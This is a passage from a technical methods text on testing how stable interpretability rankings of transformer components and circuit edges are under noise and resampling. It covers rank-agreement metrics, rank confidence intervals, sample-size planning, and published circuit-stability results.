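In the example, if A_d stays at 1 beyond the eighth head, RBO is 0.95 for p = 0.5 and 0.93 for p = 0.9. The second score is weaker evidence of agreement because its chance level is 0.71, compared with 0.25 for the first. With p = 0.9, the average depth is ten, which is past the end of the list, where agreement is guaranteed. The chance level is lower for longer lists, and with 144 heads it is only 0.07 at p = 0.9.

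Some versions of RBO stop the sum at the end of the list. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) defines it this way, which would give two identical rankings of eight heads a score of only 0.57 at p = 0.9. A researcher should test an RBO implementation on two copies of the same ranking before trusting its output.

Both the top-k index and RBO treat a swap between near-ties like any other swap at the same position. The scores can correct this. Vigna generalizes τ by giving each pair a weight, which may be any non-negative number that doesn't depend on the order of the two items. For component scores, the margin without noise is a natural weight:

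τ_w = 1 − 2 × (total margin of discordant pairs) / (total margin of all pairs)

In the example, the margins of all 28 pairs add up to 10.22 and those of the seven discordant pairs add up to 0.14, so τ_w = 0.97. The difference between τ = 0.50 and τ_w = 0.97 means that noise swapped only heads with nearly equal scores. But the circuit can change even when τ_w is high, as the top three heads show.

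Another option is Pearson's correlation of the raw scores, which is 0.997 here, but one or two very large scores can dominate it. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that grade other models' answers, compares each component's direct contribution to the grade with the effect of patching that component. For one pair of answers and 64 components, Pearson's correlation was 0.42 and Spearman's was 0.125. The paper attributes this gap to single extreme components. Pearson's correlation also equals 1 if every score halves, so it doesn't detect that change.

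The researcher can detect a general loss of effect with a weighted Jaccard index. Each head has two absolute scores, and the index is the sum of the smaller scores divided by the sum of the larger ones. It is 0.93 in the example and would be 0.5 if all scores halved.

### Following one head

Since papers name particular heads, the most direct test of their claims is rank displacement, a component's rank with noise minus its rank without noise. C fell one place, so its displacement is +1. H rose three places, a displacement of −3, but its score increased by only 0.04. A displacement therefore means little without the component's scores with and without noise.

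Two rankings can agree well overall even when one component's rank differs greatly between them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared a gradient approximation with full patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. The approximation recovered 95% of the top 20 heads. But it ranked head 11 of layer 4 (counting both from zero) only 27th, while full patching ranked it 7th. That head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, and a paper that relied on the approximation would have left it out.

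*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports both overall agreement and the ranks of named heads, so readers can see which claims about individual heads depend on the method. It ranks 1,600 heads with a gradient-based method, once with the paths that run through later layers and once without them. The two rankings have a ρ of 0.68 and share 30 of their top 40 heads but only 5 of their top 8. Of four heads the paper names, one stayed in second place, two moved by one place, and one moved between third and ninth.

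The average displacement over many noise draws can be misleading because a rise of three places cancels a fall of three. The range of ranks a head occupies in, say, 90% of the draws is more informative.

### Signs and ties

All scores in the example are positive, so the signed and absolute rankings are the same. If noise changed B's score from 0.60 to −0.61, the absolute ranking would not reflect the change of sign, so τ would still be 0.50 and the top-four Jaccard index would be 1. In the signed ranking, B would fall from second place to last, τ would drop to 0.07, and the top-four index would drop to 0.6.

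Rankings by absolute score therefore need a separate check of the signs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines sign agreement as the share of the top k that both rankings select with the same sign. For the top four heads here, it would be 0.75. A stricter version also requires the same rank. Only head A meets that requirement, so the score would be 0.25.

Ties can also inflate the measured agreement. They are common when a researcher patches one token position at a time, because any activation before the first token that differs between the two prompts scores exactly zero. If the code then lists tied components by layer number, they appear in the same order in both rankings. If 100 of 144 components tied this way, nearly half of all pairs would agree automatically. Corsi and Urbano found the same inflation in search results when they broke ties by document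 number.

There are two standard ways to correct τ for ties. τ_a is the average τ over all ways of breaking the ties at random. τ_b is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs that are not tied. If the two rankings have different ties, the divisor is the geometric mean of their counts of untied pairs.

A tie can also mean that the measurements are too noisy to tell which of two items comes first. Suppose the researcher decides that the data can't separate C from D, or heads E to H from each other, and treats both groups as ties. The other 21 pairs all keep their order, so τ_b = 1 and τ_a = 21/28 = 0.75. τ_b is the better choice for a noise test because it covers only the distinctions that the data support, provided the researcher reports how many pairs were tied. Otherwise, a loose definition of a tie could make any ranking look stable.

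### Precedents in explanations of input features

Rank correlation and top-k overlap entered noise tests through research on explanations that score each pixel or word of the input, rather than each model component, by its importance for the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) applied both measures, using the absolute values of the scores, to 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for each of the three explanation methods they tried, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average.

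That is a large change, although two random rankings of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The figure probably also exaggerates how different the explanations looked. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the importance maps largely intact, and a neighbouring pixel can replace another in the top 1,000. Two attention heads with the same function could swap ranks in a similar way.

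Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured changes in the scores themselves. They searched the neighbourhood of an input x for the point x′ that maximizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where f gives the vector of importance scores. In one photograph of a dog, the perturbation they found moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different explanation. The ratio measures how fast scores can change, which is useful for worst cases, but it can't show whether a ranking holds. Halving every score would make it large without moving any component, while the swap between C and D hardly affects it. They also point out that no single value of the ratio is ideal and use it only to compare methods.

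Later work on text kept the two older measures with some changes. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) replaces negative values of ρ with zero before averaging and compares the top half of the words in each sentence. Both choices raise the scores expected by chance. Two random halves of a sentence share 50% of their words on average, and unrelated rankings have an average ρ above zero when negative values are counted as zero.

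Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ask in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* how far down a ranking can be trusted. They run an explanation method many times on the same input and estimate a distribution of scores for each feature. The ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the distributions of the top k features are all sufficiently distinct from each other. They measure the distinctness of two distributions as one minus the ratio of the area they share to the total area they cover.

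This definition could work for components if noise draws replaced repeated runs, but it has two problems. First, it never compares the last component in the top set with the first one outside it. If each head's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, A, B and C are clearly distinct but C and D are not, so the ranking counts as 3-stable even though D could easily replace C in the top three. Second, the definition compares each score's distribution separately, so it would treat two heads as inseparable even if noise always moved their scores together and never changed their order.

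### What to report

A noise test should report at least these figures, and say whether the ranking is signed or absolute:

- The top-k Jaccard index for the k that defines the circuit, along with the number of swaps, the chance level and the values for nearby k. In the example, 0.5 for the top three would appear next to 1 for the top four.
- The margin at the cutoff, which is 0.01 between C and D.
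- Kendall's τ_b over all components and again over the originally selected ones. For the top four heads it is 0.67, because one of six pairs changes order.
- The rank and score of every component that the paper names, with and without noise.

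## Deciding how many inputs and noise draws are needed

All of these figures come from a limited number of prompts and noise draws. With too few of either, the ranking will shift between runs whether or not the model is sensitive to noise. A noise test can follow five steps:

1. Draw n pairs of prompts from the source and keep them fixed. Choose the noise level, the size of the top set, and signed or absolute scores before seeing any results.
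2. Score every component on every pair without noise. Store the scores in a table with one row per pair and one column per component.
3. Draw m independent noise vectors for each pair, add each one to both prompts of the pair, and score every component again. All components get the same draws.
4. Average each column with and without noise, rank the averages, and compare the two rankings.
5. Draw new sets of n rows from the table with replacement, and repeat step 4 on each set.

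In GPT-2 small, scoring all 156 heads and MLPs on one version of a pair takes 158 runs, one for each of the two prompts and one for each patched component. With one noise draw per pair, each pair has an original and a noisy version, so a test with 100 pairs takes 31,600 runs. Step 5 reuses stored scores, so it takes almost no compute.

### Why both rankings use the same prompts

Some prompts give large scores to almost every component, for instance because the model is more confident on them. If the noisy and noise-free rankings used different prompts, these differences would look like effects of noise. Suppose a head's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and noise typically moves its score on any one prompt by 0.2. Two noise-free averages over different sets of 100 prompts will typically differ by 0.07. A noisy and a noise-free average over the same 100 prompts will typically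 differ by only 0.02, all of it due to noise.

Using the same prompts for two heads also makes the comparison between them more precise when their scores are positively correlated. If each head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts and the correlation between them is 0.5, the difference between the heads on a shared prompt also has a standard deviation of 0.5. On separate prompts it would be 0.71, and the researcher would need twice as many prompts for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation on shared prompts falls to 0.22.

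Scoring two heads on the same prompts doesn't always reduce the spread of the difference between their scores. If one head takes over when the other is weak, their scores are negatively correlated, and the difference varies more than it would if each head were scored on separate prompts. The paired spread is still the right one to use, because the ranking compares heads on shared prompts.

### More prompts or more noise draws

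With n prompts and m noise draws for each, the variance of a component's mean noisy score is

σ_a²/n + σ_b²/(nm)

where σ_a is the standard deviation between prompts and σ_b is the standard deviation between noise draws on the same prompt. For σ_a = 0.5 and σ_b = 0.2:

| Prompts n | Noise draws m | Versions of pairs to score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 0.050 |
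| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.038 |
| 550 | 1 | 1,100 | 0.023 |

Ten times as many draws reduce the standard error by only 6%, and an infinite number would leave it at 0.050, because draws don't affect the first term. Using the same number of runs on new prompts more than halves the standard error.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, found the same pattern in a method that scores an input feature by shuffling its values and measuring how much the prediction error rises. In their simulations, the spread of the scores fell as they added observations but hardly changed as they added shuffles. Their models were simple known functions, so these results don't show how large σ_a and σ_b are in a transformer. A pilot with, say, 50 prompts and two noise draws per prompt would give a rough estimate of both.

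The formula assumes that each prompt gets its own draws. Reusing one noise vector for every prompt could push all the scores the same way, and averaging over prompts would not remove that error. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts from the same template are not. If a head's average score varies between the 15 IOI templates with a standard deviation of 0.2, this alone adds a standard error of 0.05 to any claim about sentences of this kind. Adding more names and objects to the same 15 templates won't reduce it.

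Extra draws are more useful for measuring how much noise changes a score. Subtracting the noise-free score on the same prompt removes most of the variation between prompts. If the average effect of noise varies between prompts by only 0.05, the standard error of the mean change at n = 100 is 0.021 with one draw and 0.008 with ten, which is about as precise as using 550 prompts with one draw each. Extra draws also help estimate how often a head stays in the top ten. If the true figure is 80% of draws, the standard error is 13 percentage points with ten draws and 4 with a hundred.

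Averaging over many prompts can also hide the effect of noise. If noise moves a head's score by 0.2 on each prompt, it moves the head's average by about 0.02 over 100 prompts and 0.006 over 1,000. The ranking of the averages may therefore look stable even though noise changes the ranking on every prompt. The researcher should also report agreement for individual prompts, especially when explaining individual outputs.

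### When a sample can order two components

Let Δ be the true margin between two components and s the standard deviation of their paired difference across prompts. A sample of n prompts puts them in the right order with probability

Φ(Δ√n / s)

If the true margin between two components is Δ = 0.05 and the per-prompt differences have standard deviation s = 0.5, the sample ranks them correctly 84% of the time at n = 100 and 98% at n = 400. But the researcher doesn't know the true margin and has to judge from the sample whether the order is real. A 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero only if the observed margin is more than 1.96 standard errors. At n = 400, that happens in 52% of samples. Raising this to 80% takes about 785 prompts.

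Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for planning the sample size. They rank input features, not model components, but many of their scores are also averages over a sample. For components scored on shared prompts, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 s / Δ)²

which gives 384 prompts in this example. They suggest adding a small buffer, such as 10%, but even with the buffer the test would miss the difference nearly half the time, so 785 is the safer target.

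Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A margin of 0.01 would need about 9,600 by the same formula, and a researcher who can't run that many should report the two components as tied.

### Bootstrap selection frequencies

The bootstrap in step 5 treats the observed prompts as a stand-in for the source they came from. A bootstrap set of 100 rows leaves out about 37 of the original prompts and repeats others. Each row keeps its noisy and noise-free scores together, so the comparison stays paired. If the circuit depends on more than the average scores, such as whether its edges connect, the researcher has to rerun the whole procedure on every bootstrap set.

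A component's selection frequency is the share of bootstrap sets in which it makes the cutoff. This is more informative than one list of ten heads, because it separates a head that always makes the list from one that makes it 55% of the time. However, a selection frequency of 95% does not mean a 95% probability that the head belongs in the top ten. If two heads with exactly the same true mean compete for tenth place, the bootstrap favours whichever scored higher in the original sample, and each head's frequency is about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. In about one sample out of ten, one of the two will exceed 95% by luck.

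For the same reason, bootstrap sets agree with each other a little more than fresh samples would. With these two tied heads, two fresh samples of prompts would choose the same head half the time, but two bootstrap sets from one sample would do so two thirds of the time on average. The 0.8 threshold for the Jaccard index comes from Méloux and colleagues, who tentatively suggest it as a minimum for the pairwise average over at least 100 bootstrap sets, although their own circuits fell below it on average.

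### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a score can't be read as an interval for a rank. Two heads that score 0.60 ± 0.10 and 0.55 ± 0.10 have overlapping intervals, but their order is clear if their paired difference is 0.05 ± 0.02. A head's rank can also be uncertain when its score is precise. If a head scores 0.050 ± 0.002 and forty other heads score between 0.048 and 0.052, it could hold any of 41 places.

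The range of ranks that a component occupies in the middle 90% of bootstrap sets can't be relied on to contain its true rank 90% of the time, as Neuhof and Benjamini found when they tested such ranges in simulations. The problem is the same as with the tied heads, because the bootstrap starts from a sample in which chance has already separated components that are equal.

A sounder method compares components in pairs. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) proposed one version, and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides it as an R package. To find the interval for the rank of one component out of *p*, the researcher compares it with every other component. If *a* components score significantly higher and *b* score significantly lower, the interval runs from *a* + 1 to *p*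 − *b*. The standard error of each difference accounts for how the two scores vary together, so the method benefits from scoring all components on the same prompts.

Neuhof and Benjamini count in the same way, using paired t-tests. One of their examples ranks seven input features of a model that predicts bicycle rentals, using 50 records:

| Feature | Mean importance | Observed rank | 90% interval for the rank |
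|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

Two features rank clearly above "working day" and two clearly below, so its true rank is between 3 and 5. The order of temperature and month is clear, but neither can be separated from the feature ranked between them. The probability that all seven rank intervals contain the true ranks is at least 90%.

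Simultaneous rank intervals also give a top-k set that includes all the true top k components with at least the stated probability. The set contains every component whose interval includes rank k or better, so it may have more than k members. In the earlier example with eight heads, suppose the data can separate only scores more than 0.06 apart. C and D then both have the interval 3–4, and the top-three set has four members, A to D. C led D by only 0.01, so reporting all four is more accurate than choosing C.

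### Correcting for many comparisons

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. If all the heads were equally important, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 515 significant differences on average. The threshold has to rise with the number of comparisons, and so does the number of prompts. The table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% error equally among all comparisons. The last column gives the number of prompts at which a true margin of 0.05 just reaches the threshold, again with s = 0.5:

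| Claim | Comparisons | Standard errors needed | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named head outranks another | 1 | 1.96 | 384 |
| The rank of one named head | 143 | 3.58 | about 1,300 |
| The ranks of all heads | 10,296 | 4.57 | about 2,100 |

The first two rows apply only if the researcher chose the heads before seeing the scores. The model's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs.

Some corrections are less strict. Holm's procedure, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests K, the next by K − 1, and so on. Chetverikov and colleagues set the threshold by simulating how large the biggest difference between any two components would be by chance, given how their scores vary together. These methods are still cautious. In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals meant to cover all the true ranks 90% of the time did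 so almost always, so they were wider than necessary.

Leaving out irrelevant components helps more. Mogstad and colleagues obtained narrow intervals when they ranked the 50 most populous American commuting zones by social mobility, but the ranking became much less informative when they included all the zones. In a data set with 118 features, Neuhof and Benjamini found 31 with zero importance, all of which got the same interval of 31 places. They recommend filtering out such features first. For attention heads, the filter should use separate prompts, because if it uses the same scores as the ranking, heads that pass the filter by chance can also rank too high.

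Goldwasser and Hooker avoid most of the correction by verifying a ranking from the top down. They compare the highest scorer with every other feature and accept its rank only if every comparison is significant. They then repeat this for second place and continue down the ranking until a comparison fails. Because the leader must win every comparison, they don't need to correct for the number of comparisons, and the p-value accounts for the leader having been chosen by its score. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the threshold is the usual 1.96 standard errors.

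Even this more powerful test could not verify the top feature on more than a quarter of the inputs in a credit data set. The test also assumes that the scores are independent, which is untrue of heads scored on shared prompts. Its error rates stayed within the limit for a method with mildly correlated scores, but heads can be strongly correlated, so paired intervals are safer for components.

All the methods based on averages can fail if a few prompts produce enormous scores. In a simulation with extremely long-tailed scores, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals with Holm's correction covered all the true ranks in 8% of samples of 100 observations and 1% of samples of 3,000. A head that does nothing on 499 prompts and has a huge effect on the 500th could cause the same failure. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a robust test. However, a test that discards extreme scores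 ranks heads by their effect on typical prompts, so a head that matters only on rare prompts will rank low.

### Inflated scores at the top

Chance usually inflates the scores of high-ranking components. If all 144 heads had a true mean of 0.30 and independent standard errors of 0.05, the highest estimate would average about 0.43. Reporting that figure would overstate the head's effect by more than 40%.

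On new prompts, the same head would score 0.30 on average. In a noise test, this drop can be mistaken for an effect of the noise. If a researcher selects the top ten heads without noise and then measures them with noise on other prompts, the heads' scores will drop even if the noise does nothing. Using the same prompts for both measurements avoids most of this problem, because the prompts that happened to raise a head's score are in both averages.

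The researcher can rank the components on half of the prompts and report the top components' scores on the other half. This leaves fewer prompts for the ranking, but the reported scores no longer include the luck that put those components at the top. Simultaneous intervals for ranks don't need this split, because they cover all components at once, including any the researcher selects later.

### Checking results while sampling continues

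A researcher may score 100 prompts, see that the tenth- and eleventh-ranked heads are nearly tied, and score more. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under this procedure, because each look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Someone who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference between two identical heads about 14% of the time.

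Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this. One is a sequential test with a stricter threshold, which remains valid however many times the results are checked. The other discards the scores of two features that the test failed to separate and draws a larger, fresh sample for those two alone. Exact patching suits the second method because every component needs its own run anyway, so the extra prompts can be run only for the heads near the cutoff.

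*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops sequential intervals for interpretability experiments. The researcher first defines the target as the average of a bounded score over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. For patching, the score is the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores, clipped between 0 and 1. The method then gives an interval after every prompt. With a probability of at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can check the results and stop at any time.

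The simplest version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that for a sample size fixed in advance, an interval with half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) fails with probability at most δ. To allow for checking after every prompt, the method divides δ among all sample sizes and gives size n a share of

δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. At n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, allowing for a look at every step increases the half-width from 0.030 to 0.070.

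This half-width doesn't shrink when the scores vary less. A second version accounts for the variation by using an imaginary bet against each candidate value v of the true average. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after every prompt by 1 + λ(B − v), where B is the observed score and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If v is the true average, the game is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains every v for which the capital is still below 20.

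Asiaee tested both versions on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuits restored 96% to 97% of the clean behaviour on average. The Hoeffding version needed 1,875 prompts to show that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90%, while the betting version needed 102. At 2,000 prompts, the half-width was about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting.

These results are about whole circuits, but the method can also compare two components on the same prompts and stop when the interval for their difference excludes zero. Asiaee does this for two compressed versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The estimated difference was −0.033, with a half-width of 0.067 for the Hoeffding interval and 0.016 for the betting interval, so only the betting interval excluded zero. With K comparisons, each gets an error allowance of δ/K. Asiaee advises researchers who scan many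 components without this correction to state that their intervals are optimistic.

For rankings, this setup needs a score range from −1 to 1. Clipping at zero gives a head that works against the right answer the same score as a head that does nothing, so the order at the bottom of a signed ranking is lost. The wider range avoids most of this problem, but it also widens the intervals. The guarantee covers only sampling error for the stated source of prompts, not whether deleting some prompts would change the selection.

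### Two noise-free halves as a yardstick

Suppose the noisy and noise-free rankings share eight of their top ten heads, a Jaccard index of 0.67. Whether this is poor depends on how well two noise-free rankings would agree. The researcher can find out by splitting the prompts at random into halves A and B and making three comparisons:

| Rankings compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| A without noise and A with noise | The noise |
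| A without noise and B without noise | The prompts |
| A without noise and B with noise | Both |

If noise alone gives 0.67 and different prompts alone give 0.82 (nine shared heads), noise disturbs the ranking more than sampling does, and the model's sensitivity to noise is a concern. If different prompts alone give 0.43 (six shared heads), most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. The last comparison shows whether noise adds to that uncertainty. If it is also near 0.43, noise hardly changes how much the ranking would vary if the study were repeated on new prompts.

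All three comparisons should use half the prompts. A noisy ranking from all 200 prompts would have an unfair advantage over a baseline from two sets of 100, since larger samples give more stable averages. A single split can also be unrepresentative by chance, so the researcher should average over perhaps 100 random splits and keep the same mix of templates in both halves. When the noise-free halves share only six of ten heads, the researcher should use the next runs to test new prompts rather than more noise draws or noise levels.

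## How much scores and circuits vary in published tests

Researchers have measured how much rankings change between samples of prompts far more often than how much they change under input noise. Méloux and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They treated edges as the components and tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (a version trained to follow instructions) on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

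### Scores from one prompt to the next

The first experiment patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on every IOI prompt. An edge's coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of its score across prompts divided by the absolute value of its mean score. With exact patching, the CV was often close to 0.5. With EAP, which estimates the same scores by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output, the CV often exceeded 1. EAP generally gave smaller means and standard deviations, but the means shrank more.

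Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that a component's effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property" seems too strong for the exact scores. If an edge's scores are roughly normal with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, they have the same sign on about 98% of prompts.

Averaging over prompts also makes a CV of 0.5 matter much less. Suppose two edges have mean scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and vary independently. With a CV of 0.5, the weaker edge outscores the stronger one on 38% of single prompts, but in only 0.1% of averages over 100 prompts. With a CV of 1, the figures are 44% and 6%. A ranking averaged over 100 prompts should therefore get gaps of this size right most of the time, but the scores of edges near a circuit's cutoff can be much closer together.

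The exact scores cover only GPT-2 small because they take so much computation. An appendix adds a second plot, labeled Greater-Than in its heading but IOI in its caption, so the exact result may cover one task or two.

### Circuits from resampled and reworded prompts

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and the corrupted input. They ran it on 100 bootstrap sets, on new datasets from the same kind of source, and on reworded prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits:

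| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
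| Published mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues considered the agreement prompts too simple to reword, so the published means cover different sets of tasks and are not directly comparable. On the five combinations of model and task that went through all three tests, the mean falls to 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets. Their appendix tables have no row for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

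GPT-2 small's perfect index of 1.00 on agreement is weak evidence of a stable ranking, because the original dataset gives a circuit of only one edge with the same settings. The same edge most likely came first in every bootstrap set, and the index doesn't measure whether the edges below it kept their order. Without this result, the bootstrap mean is 0.50.

At the other extreme, Llama Instruct on Greater-Than has an index of 0.33. Its circuit from the original dataset has 16 edges, and if the bootstrap circuits are about as large, two of them typically share eight. For GPT-2 small on IOI, with 20 edges and an index of 0.67, the same calculation gives 16 shared edges. Two random sets of 20 from the model's 32,491 edges would almost never share even one, so the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits is clearly not due to chance. But if a paper listed the 20 edges from one sample, about four of them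 would probably be missing from the next sample's circuit.

The index can also vary widely between pairs of circuits. For Llama on IOI, its mean is 0.39 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so some pairs must be nearly identical and others nearly disjoint. In GPT-2 small, the indices sometimes form separate clusters, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that several incompatible circuits fit the data equally well. But with so few edges, the index can take only a few values, and one or two near-ties at the cutoff could also produce the clusters.

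They also report that circuits are less stable in larger models. The bootstrap scores on IOI fit this claim, with 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. On new datasets, however, Llama scores 0.86, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 0.88. Three models, two of which share a base, are too few to establish a trend with size.

### Why the bootstrap results look worse

Results from bootstrap sets normally agree slightly more than results from fresh datasets of the same size, but here they agree far less. Fresh datasets contain sampling noise too, so the two experiments must differ in some other way, perhaps in the number or variety of prompts. Méloux and colleagues instead interpret the gap as evidence that a circuit is more robust to changes in meaning than to sampling noise.

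For Llama on IOI, the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's) averages 0.66 on bootstrap sets and 0.15 on new datasets. Resampling can't explain the gap, because the circuit found on the original dataset, without resampling, already has an error of 0.65. The original prompts may be harder, or the circuits found on them may be smaller. Either way, the comparison between 0.43 and 0.75 does not isolate the effect of resampling.

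The missing agreement rows also distort the error rates. The published averages are 0.440 for the bootstrap, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for rewording, so rewording appears to have half the error rate of new datasets. On the five combinations that all three share, the averages are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, which puts rewording and new datasets almost level.

These errors limit what the Llama results can show. On agreement, the Llama circuits differ from the full model on 74% to 80% of prompts, whichever way the data were resampled. Circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour might have edges that depend less on the sample.

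*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the edges that models use to distinguish living from non-living things. It repeated the search on three samples of prompts in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0, and all three runs reached the same faithfulness with the same number of edges. Three runs are few, but the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models are larger than any that Méloux and colleagues tested, so the results are some evidence that large models don't always give unstable circuits.

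*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides an independent check by comparing the effects of rewording the instruction and splitting the data in half, in models that rate text on a scale. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the top 200 edges before and after rewording had a Jaccard index of 0.749, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for two halves of the data and less than 0.05 for random circuits. The paper concludes that rewording changes the circuit about as much as resampling does. The split-half baseline is probably a little too low, since each half contains fewer prompts than the reworded set, but the result agrees with the mild effect of rewording in the table above.

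Larger wording changes have larger effects. When the same paper also renamed the prompt's field labels, one combination of model and task fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on the number of edges in the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a new template can even lead the model to use a different circuit.

Rewording affects circuits more when they are computed for a single prompt, with no averaging. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes an IOI prompt for which EAP-IG found no small faithful circuit, although it found one for some paraphrases of it. The edge scores followed similar patterns across paraphrases, but small differences in the scores changed which edges made the cutoff.

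### Changing the settings instead of the data

Researchers also have to choose how to estimate scores, how to combine them across prompts, and what to replace an activation with. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on Llama Instruct. They compared each circuit with the "median" circuit, which in every task is identical to at least one of the seven circuits.

The table lists how many edges each circuit has, how many it shares with the median circuit, and the Jaccard index. The shared counts follow from the published sizes and indices.

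| Estimator, averaging, replacement value | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23, 15 shared (0.417) | 3, 2 shared (0.286) | 18, 15 shared (0.536) |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted | 17, 4 shared (0.098) | 12, 2 shared (0.125) | 24, 17 shared (0.531) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted | 10, 3 shared (0.086) | 6, all shared (1.000) | 21, all shared (0.840) |
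| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 28, all shared (1.000) | 7, 2 shared (0.182) | 24, all shared (0.960) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean by position | 33, 14 shared (0.298) | 6, all shared (1.000) | 22, 21 shared (0.808) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted | 16, all shared (0.571) | 7, 2 shared (0.182) | 25, all shared (1.000) |
| Gradient at both ends, sum, corrupted | 16, 13 shared (0.419) | 9, 1 shared (0.071) | 16, 15 shared (0.577) |

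"Sum" and "median" are two ways to combine an edge's scores across prompts. "Corrupted" means ordinary patching, and "mean" means replacing the activation with its average, either overall or at each token position.

Méloux and colleagues stress the lowest figures. On Greater-Than, changing from the sum to the median and from mean to corrupted values gives an index of 0.086, because the two circuits share only three edges. On IOI, the circuit found by averaging the gradient at the clean and corrupted inputs shares one edge with the median circuit.

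Some of the other low indices are more harmless because one circuit contains the other. The 16-edge circuit on Greater-Than in the second-to-last row has an index of only 0.571, but all 16 of its edges are in the 28-edge median circuit. In an extreme case, one method selected 448 edges for the base Llama model on IOI. These include all seven edges of the median circuit, but the index is only 0.016. Across the three models, circuits range from 1 to 448 edges, compared with 3 to 33 for Llama Instruct. When sizes differ this much, researchers should report how many of the smaller circuit's edges the larger one contains, in addition to the Jaccard index.

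Other disagreements are real. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, seven settings selected the same single edge, while EAP-IG on activations selected 21 other edges.

The error rates in this experiment are strangely uniform. On IOI, the five Llama Instruct circuits that use corrupted values contain between 3 and 12 edges and have little in common, yet each has an error of 0.69. The paper treats such results as evidence that different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well, but all of them may explain it poorly. If a few edges barely influence the output, swapping them for others won't change the error, and the choice between them is nearly arbitrary.

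### How often each edge appears

Méloux and colleagues tested which edges survive changes in many settings at once by building 330 circuits in GPT-2 small while varying the resampling, averaging, intervention, estimator and pruning method. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%.

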